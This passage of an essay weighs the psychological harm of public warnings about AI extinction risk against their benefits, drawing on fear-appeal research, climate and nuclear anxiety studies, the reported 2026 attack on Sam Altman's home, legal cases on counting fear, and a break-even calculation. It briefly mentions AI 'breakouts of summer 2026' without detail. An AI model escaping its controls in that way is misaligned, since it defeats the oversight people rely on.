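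The average also doesn't show that some people were unhappy. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* reviews 14 studies, including one by Romero and colleagues in which 8 of the 27 people with the e4 variant said they felt depressed about the result a month after the test. None of the 49 people without the variant did. After ten months, 4 of the 27 still felt depressed. The study was small and used its own questionnaire, so these people may have been sad rather than clinically depressed. In interviews after the first REVEAL trial, some e4 carriers called their results "frightening", but 4 of 17 were relieved because they had expected a higher risk.

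People seem to expect news of a genetic risk to upset them more than it does. In *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, healthy adults who imagined getting a result expected worry and sadness, even when the imagined risk was low. But people who learned that they carried e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, had no significant rise in depression or anxiety in the short term, whether they were tested in trials or commercially. Critics who predict that warnings will badly distress the public could be making the same mistake.

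However, REVEAL doesn't show that all frightening news is safe for everyone to hear. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* explains that the researchers excluded people with high scores for anxiety or depression. The participants were mostly well-educated women who had volunteered to learn their risk, and the researchers explained the results to them. Someone who happens to see a post about extinction on his phone hasn't chosen to learn about the risk, and nobody checks how he is feeling first.

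### How far the results apply to AI

Of these risks, nuclear war most closely resembles an AI catastrophe. Both could kill almost everyone, ordinary people can do little to prevent either, and most people learn about them from the news. The Finnish result therefore gives a rough upper estimate of the harm from frequent fear. Suppose that one teenager in twenty feared an AI catastrophe every week, and that this fear itself raised the chance of a later disorder from 24% to 39%. In a country with a million teenagers, about 7,000 would then have a disorder because of that fear, which is too many to ignore. But the true number would be lower if much of the link found in Finland came from an underlying vulnerability, and nobody has measured how many teenagers fear AI that often.

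The climate studies are a better guide for people who are concerned about AI but seldom dwell on it, and they suggest an effect on mental health close to zero. Most of the Americans who told pollsters they were worried about human survival may be in this group. The German correlation between AI anxiety and distress doesn't show otherwise, because climate anxiety correlates similarly with general anxiety, yet most longitudinal studies have found only small effects.

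Fukushima is a poor guide to what warnings alone would do, because people there had also lost homes, neighbours and jobs. No comparable AI disaster has happened. The breakouts of summer 2026 were real, but they forced nobody to leave home. The lack of such a disaster could make fear of AI easier to put aside than fear of radiation, but it also means that people have no equivalent of a dose measurement for judging how much danger they have been in. If an AI system did cause a disaster, the Japanese figures would become much more relevant. They suggest that officials should give people accurate information quickly and avoid moving them without good reason.

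AI risk also differs from these cases because its probability is disputed. REVEAL participants received estimates based on thousands of earlier patients, and the people of Fukushima could eventually learn that their radiation doses were low. Experts on AI disagree too widely to give a frightened person a comparable estimate, so accurate information can't settle her fear the way it can correct a false belief about birth defects. She may stay anxious for longer than someone with a clear result, even a bad one, or she may decide that nobody knows and stop thinking about it.

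People also use AI every day, whereas few teenagers in 1990 had any contact with nuclear weapons. Climate change is a closer comparison because most people burn fossil fuels, and half the young people in the ten-country survey felt guilty about climate change. An office worker who asks a chatbot to draft her emails might become less afraid as she gets used to it, or each email might remind her of what she has read about the risks. If she feels that she is helping to pay for something dangerous, she could sleep slightly worse, as did the British respondents who felt responsible for climate change.

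Daily use of AI also brings losses unrelated to extinction. A translator whose clients have switched to AI is in some ways like a Fukushima evacuee, because she has lost something real and also fears the future. If she becomes depressed, researchers will have to separate the effect of losing her work from the effect of the warnings about AI, which was hard to do even in the Japanese surveys of nearly 60,000 people.

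## What frightened people do: act, give up or turn to violence

Fear also changes what people do. Someone who is afraid of an AI catastrophe might write to her senator, stop reading the news, leave university or, very rarely, attack someone. Yann LeCun says that frightened people mostly give up, while those who defend raising the alarm hope that frightened people will demand safety laws. Researchers have tested frightening messages in experiments for decades, mostly about health, and a few have now tested messages about AI.

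### Threat first, then efficacy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed a widely used model of why a frightening message leads some people to act and others to avoid the subject. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), she explains that people make two judgements, one after the other.

People first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the warning. In 1988 American officials advised 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

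If the threat seems serious, people judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If a man who is warned that he is at risk of skin cancer decides that sunscreen works and that he can use it, he tries to control the danger, for example by packing sunscreen for his next trip to the beach. If he thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help, he tries to control his fear instead. He may refuse to think about cancer, deny that he is at risk, or decide that whoever warned him is manipulating him.

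In this model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and their efficacy determines whether they act or avoid the subject. People with moderate efficacy become more willing to act as the threat grows, until it seems to outweigh anything they can do. Beyond this point, which Witte calls the critical point, they stop trying to deal with the danger and cope with their fear instead. If a message mentions no remedy, people rely on what they already believe about their chances.

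Officials often talk about the threat when people want to hear about remedies. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect them if one happened.

### The model applied to extinction

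A bus driver might read that superintelligence may kill her children by 2030. If she finds this absurd, she will ignore it, much as homeowners ignored radon. If she believes it, she sees an extremely severe threat to which she is as exposed as anyone, so she looks for something to do. She knows how to write to her senator, and it would take only ten minutes, but she doubts that one letter would change anything. The model predicts that she will avoid the subject unless someone gives her a reason to think letters work, such as a safety bill that failed by two votes.

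The same warning could prompt an engineer at an AI company to act, since he can report a safety failure or join a safety team.

The model also suggests that a stronger warning can be less effective. If a writer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and lists laws that might reduce it, a reader may stay below the critical point. If the writer says that everyone will almost certainly die, the reader may think the same laws would not help.

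Witte also treats dismissing a message as a way of controlling fear. That fits AI less well, because a person who has read the arguments and disagrees with them isn't in denial. About a quarter of Americans told pollsters that AI leaders' warnings of extinction were marketing, but nobody knows how many of them said so to comfort themselves.

Witte also counts angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor as fear control. That makes sense if the goal is for each resident to follow a safety procedure. But protesters can push a government to inspect a reactor more often or close it, and political pressure is most people's only means of reducing the risk from AI. A researcher who followed her categories strictly would count a march for AI safety laws as the same kind of response as denial.

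### Experiments with frightening messages

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw something less frightening, and measured whether their attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended.

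The table gives the results as d, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. An efficacy statement tells people that the recommended action works or that they can do it.

| Messages compared | d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
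| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| Very frightening against moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The figure is about 67% for messages with an efficacy statement and 58% for messages without one.

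These results support only part of Witte's model. Messages with efficacy statements had stronger effects, but messages without them still worked, and the team found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average. That counts against LeCun's claim that most frightened people give up.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because 202 of the 248 samples concerned health. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that he could quit, even if the caption doesn't say so. The bus driver knows of no such remedy for superintelligence. The experiments mostly dealt with dangers that people could do something about, and leaving out a remedy people already know is very different from warning them of a danger that may not have one. The messages with efficacy statements may also have differed from the rest in ways that nobody recorded.

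The most important finding for wellbeing is that very frightening messages persuaded people no better than moderately frightening ones, although the interval is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. If the same is true of AI, making a warning more frightening than it needs to be adds distress without making it more persuasive. The distress can be considerable. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by a full standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on persuasion.

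The results for one-off and repeated actions suggest that an AI warning will persuade more people to sign a petition than to campaign for years. Extinction warnings may have an advantage because extinction threatens every reader. Messages that stressed both the severity of a danger and the reader's own risk had a clear effect on behaviour, while those that stressed only severity did not.

Scholars and health organisations still disagree about how well fear works. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these findings with a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which found that the threat had a limited effect, and only on people with high efficacy. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance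 considers them ineffective.

There is also less evidence about what people do than about what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes to vaccines and intentions to get them. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It found no difference in tetanus vaccinations between people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message and people who saw one without.

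### Sharing gloom and planting trees

Climate researchers have measured behaviour on a much larger scale. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style.

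Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. Finally, they could get trees planted by doing a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a participant finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten interventions. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting.

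The gloomy message may have reduced tree planting by making people feel that a few trees were pointless, much as Witte's model would predict. Or people may have been short of time, since the messages and exercises that reduced planting took the longest and the tree task always came last. The researchers adjusted for time, and some of the negative effects remained. They mention helplessness as a possible cause but didn't test it.

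In every group, including the one that read the gloomy message, people willing to share the climate fact planted more trees than those who weren't, so they did not treat sharing as a substitute for work. Academics asked to predict the American results couldn't accurately predict the effects on planting, which is a reason to be wary of confident predictions about how people will act on warnings about AI.

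If AI warnings work like this message, they will spread quickly but lead to little effort. Jacob Coxon's posts reached 100 million people overnight, which fits the prediction about spread. It is less certain that warnings lead to little effort, because someone could reasonably skip a search through rows of digits and still phone a senator or attend a public meeting.

The kind of fear may also matter. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release about research led by Anglia Ruskin University, reports that people who felt fear were more likely to support climate policies, while people who felt dread were less likely to. The researchers asked how people felt at that moment, for whatever reason, so the study doesn't show that climate forecasts that cause dread reduce support for policies. But it suggests that surveys of AI anxiety should ask about fear and dread separately.

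### Tests with AI messages

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Some read an article about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, while a control group read none of these articles. The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, although people found it less credible than the others.

All three articles increased support for regulating AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, which helps explain their support and fits Witte's emphasis on efficacy. But fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people more inclined to look for information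 about AI risks and discuss them.

These results weaken the case for frightening people to win support for ordinary safety rules, since hope did at least as well. They do less to weaken the case for using fear to promote a pause, a more drastic step that people may accept only if they feel the danger is extreme. Both conclusions rest on a single study, which measured what people supported and how they felt rather than whether they later contacted anyone in government.

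Other studies of AI messages also didn't measure whether people acted. After the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 96% of respondents agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, according to Kestin and Soares. Those who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident in them. That is some evidence against denial, because people protecting themselves from a frightening idea would probably have lowered their estimates or become less sure. The campaigners who compared messages about jobs, children and extinction only asked people which ones they found compelling.

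### Leaving university and not saving

Fear of catastrophe has changed some people's plans. François Chollet's acquaintances stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. The same year, *Forbes* reported that a student had left MIT after worrying that AI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk.

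The student gave up her degree, but in Witte's terms she was trying to control the danger, as is Soares, who works on it full time. Chollet's acquaintances may simply have despaired. Leaving university or no longer saving therefore isn't enough to show that someone has given up, because it also matters what they are doing instead.

Saving nothing for retirement is hard to justify unless catastrophe is nearly certain. If a woman of 30 thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill her before she retires, the expected benefit of each dollar she saves falls by about a tenth. That might be a reason to save slightly less. But if she saves nothing and the catastrophe never comes, she could be poor for twenty years.

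These stories are well enough attested, but we can't tell from them how many people have made such choices. Chollet was repeating what people had told him, and a journalist who looks for a student who left university over AI will probably find one, because so many students leave each year. Andrew Ng's account of students who didn't want to work in AI and Jensen Huang's worry about graduates avoiding software engineering have the same weakness.

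Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A pension company could check whether its younger customers cut their contributions after September 2026, and ask those who did for their reasons. A university could ask departing students whether AI played a part. Both would need to list job loss and extinction as separate answers.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set an exterior gate alight but hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

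Prosecutors say he was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". The document discussed "our impending extinction", called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he admitted in it that he had tried to kill the chief executive, and he emailed a version to his former college on the day of the attack.

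He faces federal and state charges. Federal prosecutors accuse him of attempting to damage and destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson, possession of a destructive device and other crimes, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges carry 19 years to life.

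A judge ordered him held without bail at his first appearance in state court on 14 April, according to 1News (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that an "acute mental health crisis" appeared to have driven his actions. She called the attack "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Jenkins replied that the attack clearly targeted Altman, ABC News (2026) reported. The defendant pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026).

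ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing in his case on 8 July. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She also said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now getting treatment.

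The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, neither the state and federal charges nor the defence's account of his illness had been tested at trial, and the law presumes him innocent.

### The dispute over blame

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, blamed people who warn of catastrophe. "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," he wrote on X, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Jenkins also asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI.

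Krishnan's accusation could mean that people who warn about AI urged others to commit violence, or that their warnings made violence more likely even though they opposed it. The first reading has little support. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares say that violence would damage their cause, and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on the day it happened.

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI has an interest in showing that he was barely involved. If its count is right, he posted fewer than two messages a month, but he could have read the forum much more often than that.

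The second reading is more plausible. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could conclude that killing the executives would save lives. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, denied that the AI safety community was to blame. But he granted that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, and said preventing radicalisation needed continuing effort.

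Other X users pointed out that AI executives have often issued similar warnings. Altman has said that AI could lead to extreme outcomes, including mass destruction. This is a good answer to an executive who blames only campaigners, but both groups could have made violence more likely.

Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". These statements are compatible, since a justified fear doesn't justify violence. His request also served his own interests, because OpenAI would benefit if its critics softened their language, but it is still reasonable advice for anyone who publishes executives' home addresses or describes them as murderers.

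If the defence is right about Moreno-Gama's illness, the effect of the warnings is harder to judge. People with psychosis often build their delusions from the news and technology around them. Talk of extinction could have supplied the subject of his beliefs while the illness led him to violence. Without that talk, he might have chosen a different target or attacked nobody.

The alleged document also points to a gap in the usual advice to give frightened people efficacy. In Witte's model, people either follow a recommended action or control their fear, with no separate category for someone who chooses a violent action of his own. According to prosecutors, the author thought murder was a way to do something about the danger. People who warn about AI should therefore say not only that the danger can be reduced, but also how to reduce it lawfully and why violence would make things worse.

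### What would show that alarm causes violence

One case can show that violence is possible, but not how often alarm leads to it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned about human survival. That share amounts to roughly 100 million people, hardly any of whom have attacked anyone. Violence is clearly a very rare response to this fear, but it can still kill people, and we can't tell from its rarity whether more alarm would make it more common.

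People can also turn to violence over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a new data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. The police had not given a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policies or data centres. Opponents of data centres often complain about noise and electricity bills.

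Political violence may also be becoming more acceptable for reasons unrelated to AI. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or companies in support of their beliefs. If attacks on all kinds of people rose by half, we could learn little about the effect of extinction warnings from a similar rise in attacks on AI executives.

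To find out whether alarm adds to the violence, researchers could count threats and attacks against AI companies over several years and compare them with those against other companies, such as banks and drug companies. They would look for a larger rise at AI companies than at the others after bursts of alarm such as the one in September 2026. They could then use court records and the suspects' writings to learn what each suspect had read and was angry about.

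Even a careful count might not settle the question quickly, because the numbers are likely to be small. Suppose there were three serious threats in the six months before September 2026 and nine in the six months after. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, chance alone would still split twelve threats at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. Companies might also report more threats after a well-known attack simply because they were recording them more carefully.

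## How distress should count in decisions about precaution

If fumes from a factory gave a whole town headaches, a government deciding whether to regulate the factory would count the headaches as a harm. Some legal scholars think it should count fear in the same way. Critics of alarm about AI also need a way to count distress, because they want to weigh the distress that warnings cause against whatever the warnings achieve. But anyone who counts that distress should also count the fear people feel because companies are building advanced AI, and that fear can be a reason for caution.

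### Putting a price on fear

In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004) proposes adding fear and anxiety to cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a money value on each effect of a policy and compare the gains with the losses. Officials already do this for minor complaints such as headaches, coughs and nausea. Under Adler's proposal, they would predict how many "fear-days" a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price, based on what people tell interviewers they would pay to avoid a day of fear.

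Suppose a leaking waste site keeps 1,000 neighbours afraid for 200 days a year, and people would typically pay $50 to avoid a day like that. The fear then costs $10 million a year. An $8 million clean-up that ended the fear would pay for itself within a year, even if the leak never made anyone ill.

Adler designed the method to measure what regulators achieve when they remove a hazard, but officials could also use it to count the fear-days that a warning adds. The method suits fear of extinction less well than headaches, because a headache isn't about anything and people can price it on its own. A woman asked what she would pay to avoid a day of fearing that AI will kill her children may name what she would pay to keep them alive, and the analyst would then count the danger twice. A standard price per day also fits mild worry better than distress that has kept someone awake for weeks.

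### When people fear a small risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people think about how bad it would be and neglect how likely it is. For example, vivid reports of shark attacks in the summer of 2001 led to a public outcry in the United States and eventually to new regulations, despite no reliable evidence that attacks had increased.

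Sunstein still thinks governments should give such fears some weight. A woman who is terrified of flying may be right to take the train even if she knows her terror is irrational, because the flight would be miserable. People who wrongly believe that their tap water is unsafe also suffer a real loss. Sunstein would try giving them information first. If that failed, he would accept a cheap measure that removed the fear, though he warns that a measure can also make fear worse. Compulsory labels on genetically modified food, for example, may suggest a danger that doesn't exist. Compulsory safety tests for AI could reassure people or convince them that the danger must be serious.

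Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) centrally argues that precautions can create dangers too. One chapter, *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, uses the term "system neglect" for people's failure to notice these dangers. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein wrote that a strict rule of precaution "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing is also risky. A pause in AI development might delay a cure for a disease or let a less careful developer take the lead. Frightened people may judge such trade-offs poorly. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) says that people who face a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures against it.

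All this helps the critics of alarm if the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny, but experts don't agree that it is. For catastrophic risks of unknown probability, Sunstein proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a later chapter of *Laws of Fear*. Under this principle, officials would compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He also wrote in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend resources to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster". Critics therefore need to show that fear of AI is excessive before they can use Sunstein's work to dismiss it.

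### When the frightening news is true

An accurate warning can still hurt people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a psychological reaction hazard, in which true information makes people worse off by causing sadness, disappointment or some other psychological effect. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the example of a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a distant war. She will die in peace unless the letter with the news reaches her first, in which case she will spend her last days in despair.

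It is easy to sympathise with someone who hides that letter. The mother can do nothing for her son, and she will never find out unless someone tells her. Most people who hear about AI risk, by contrast, have years to live and at least a little influence over what happens.

They may also find out anyway. Bostrom points out that when people are bound to learn of a misfortune eventually, their disappointment is in a sense "committed" when the misfortune happens. If AI does cause a disaster and people live long enough to notice, the warning will have brought some of their distress forward. If no disaster comes, the warning will have caused distress they would otherwise have escaped. The amount of distress a warning adds therefore depends partly on whether it is true.

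Bostrom doesn't argue for hiding such news. He says that even the mother might be better off knowing, because on some theories of wellbeing a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of important facts about what matters most to her. He also says he isn't trying to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. His term describes a harm, which someone still has to compare with what the information makes possible.

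### The residents near Three Mile Island

People have already used their own distress as an argument against a dangerous technology. On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other, Unit 1, was off for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it off until the commission could decide whether it was safe to run.

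A group of local residents, People Against Nuclear Energy, opposed any restart. They said it would severely damage the mental health of people living nearby and make their communities less stable. They wanted the commission to study these effects, but it refused to take evidence on them.

The residents sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major decisions. In 1982 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed with them in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The majority held that the commission had to find out whether the possible psychological effects were significant enough to require a further environmental study. The third judge objected that the ruling gave the residents essentially what they had sought, "a court-imposed paralysis of nuclear power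 at Three Mile Island".

On 19 April 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the court, accepted that the law covers effects on health, which can include mental health. But he said an effect counts only if it has "a reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The commission had studied the radiation, fog and warm river water that the reactor would produce, as well as the risk of an accident. The residents' distress was a less direct effect, because a restart would create a risk and their perception of that risk would then harm them. "A risk is, by definition, unrealized in the physical world," Rehnquist wrote, and he concluded that this extra link made the causal chain too long.

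In support of this conclusion, he argued that residents' relatives elsewhere in the country might also become anxious about a restart, yet nobody would expect the commission to study them. He added that people who had objected to jails in their neighbourhoods because they feared crime could equally have said that the fear would make them ill.

Rehnquist also had practical reasons. Agencies would have to spend money on psychiatric expertise they didn't otherwise need, which could leave them less able to protect the environment. They would also struggle to distinguish people whom the risk had made ill from people upset because they disagreed with the policy. He thought such disagreements belonged in politics.

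Justice William Brennan joined the ruling but wrote separately to stress that psychological injuries can count under the law. He distinguished distress caused by perceiving a risk from distress caused by directly sensing a change in the surroundings. By his reasoning, someone who can't sleep because of a data centre's hum would have a better claim than someone who can't sleep because they are worried about superintelligence.

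The justices were interpreting one statute, so the case doesn't settle whether a government ought to count fear. They said they didn't mean to "denigrate the fears" of the residents, and that Congress could give agencies clearer instructions if it wanted them to study such harm. But Rehnquist's practical worry also applies to AI. If officials gave people's distress great weight, campaigners on every side would have a reason to describe themselves as traumatised.

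The residents' argument also shows that concern for wellbeing can support caution about AI. A bus driver who lies awake over superintelligence might sleep better if researchers stopped warning her or if companies stopped building it. Decision-makers can take her distress into account without first settling which of them is to blame. A scientist preparing a speech should ask how much distress it would add. A government considering a pause should ask how much distress the pause would relieve, and how much it would cause among people who had been hoping for AI's benefits.

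### A break-even calculation

Nobody knows how much a warning about AI lowers the chance of disaster. When analysts can't measure a benefit, they sometimes work out how large it would have to be to cover the costs. NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, calls this threshold or break-even analysis. Applied to a warning, it gives the break-even reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of a disaster that would outweigh the distress the warning causes.

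The following numbers are only an illustration:

1. A warning reaches 100 million people, about as many as Jacob Coxon's posts reached overnight.
2. It distresses 5% of them, or 5 million people.
3. Each of those people loses a tenth of a year's wellbeing, as if every day for a year were a tenth worse than it would have been.
4. The total loss is 5 million × 0.1, or 500,000 years of healthy, happy life ("life-years").

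The Finnish study of teenagers who feared nuclear war allows a rough check on the estimate of 500,000 life-years. If frequent fear caused a disorder in an extra 15% of these 5 million people, 750,000 would become ill. If each was ill for a year and lost a third of that year's wellbeing, the total would be 250,000 life-years. If the illness lasted two years, the total would be 500,000. Most of the climate studies point to much smaller effects, so 500,000 is more likely to be too high than too low.

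Now suppose the disaster is human extinction. About 8 billion people would each lose perhaps 40 years, or 320 billion life-years in total. The break-even reduction is 500,000 divided by 320 billion, or about 1.6 in a million. If the warning lowers the probability of extinction by more than that, it prevents more harm on average than it causes.

For a disaster that kills one million people, the loss is 40 million life-years, and the warning would have to lower the chance of the disaster by 1.25 percentage points to break even, for example from 5% to 3.75%. That would be a large effect for a speech or a social media post.

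The table starts with the original example. Each later row changes one of that example's assumptions about distress, except the last, which changes both how many people are distressed and how much each of them loses.

| Assumption | Life-years lost to distress | Break-even for extinction | Break-even for one million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500,000 | 1.6 in a million | 1.25 points |
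| 1% of the audience distressed | 100,000 | 0.3 in a million | 0.25 points |
| 20% of the audience distressed | 2 million | 6.3 in a million | 5 points |
| Each distressed person loses half a year | 2.5 million | 7.8 in a million | 6.25 points |
| The distress lasts ten years | 5 million | 16 in a million | 12.5 points |
| All 100 million lose a whole year | 100 million | 313 in a million | No cut is large enough |

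If extinction is at stake, the assumptions about distress make little practical difference. The last row assumes more harm than anyone thinks a warning could do, and even then, cutting the risk by about 3 in 10,000 would be enough to outweigh it. Counting only the 340 million or so people in the United States raises the original figure to about 37 in a million, which is still small. Counting future generations would lower the required cut.

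For smaller disasters, the same assumptions can decide whether a warning is worthwhile. If 100,000 people would die, the break-even reduction in the original example is 12.5 percentage points. If 10,000 would die, the warning would do more harm than good even if it were certain to prevent every death. A campaigner who wants to frighten 100 million people about a moderately serious AI accident therefore needs much better evidence that the warning will help than one who warns of extinction.

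### Why very small probabilities are suspect

A threshold of 1.6 in a million is so low that almost any warning seems to pass, which is a reason to distrust the method. Suppose a stranger claims that humanity will die out unless everyone paints their roof blue. He is almost certainly wrong, but it is hard to be sure that the chance he is right is below the threshold. If it isn't, the same calculation would justify frightening 100 million people with his warning. He can also make up for a lower chance by raising the stakes, for example by including trillions of people who might live in the future. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies living a religious life.

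Small probabilities can guide decisions when there is enough data behind them. A driver who fastens her seat belt for a ten-minute trip cuts her chance of dying by far less than one in a million, but researchers know that seat belts work because they can study millions of crashes. There is no similar data for warnings about extinction. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who said that one could get a political scientist to put a probability on Norway being a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the number.

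A claim about a tiny effect is also easy to reverse. Frightening people about roofs might instead raise the risk of extinction by two in a million, perhaps by making them ignore the next warning. The evidence against that idea is no better than the evidence for the stranger's claim.

This objection is decisive against anyone who merely asserts that an AI warning must reduce the risk by more than 1.6 in a million. It is weaker against someone who can explain how the warning would help and give a defensible number for each step. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, slightly below Evan Hubinger's estimate. Suppose also that a safety law would cut the risk to 9% and that the warning would make the law one percentage point more likely to pass. The warning would then reduce the expected risk by 1% of one percentage point, or 100 in a million, which is 64 times the break-even figure.

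Those numbers are also guesses, but people can test some of them. They could check how often public pressure has led to a safety law, and engineers could study whether the tests that law required would have caught the breakouts of summer 2026. Even if a defender of the warning has overestimated by a factor of ten, the corrected figure could still be well above the threshold.

Whether the warning is worthwhile depends much more on the starting risk than on the distress. If the chance of extinction is 0.16% and the other guesses stay the same, the warning does about as much good as harm. At 0.01%, it does more harm than good. At Jensen Huang's estimate of 0%, the warning has no risk to reduce, so nothing would justify the distress.

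### Warnings that don't reduce the risk

If a warning doesn't reduce the risk at all, it can't break even, because the distress it causes doesn't make anyone safer. That could happen if governments ignored the warning, if everyone able to act already knew, or if the danger was real but no law or safety research could reduce it. A fatalist who tells the public that everyone will die whatever they do can't defend himself with this kind of calculation and would have to appeal to people's right to know.

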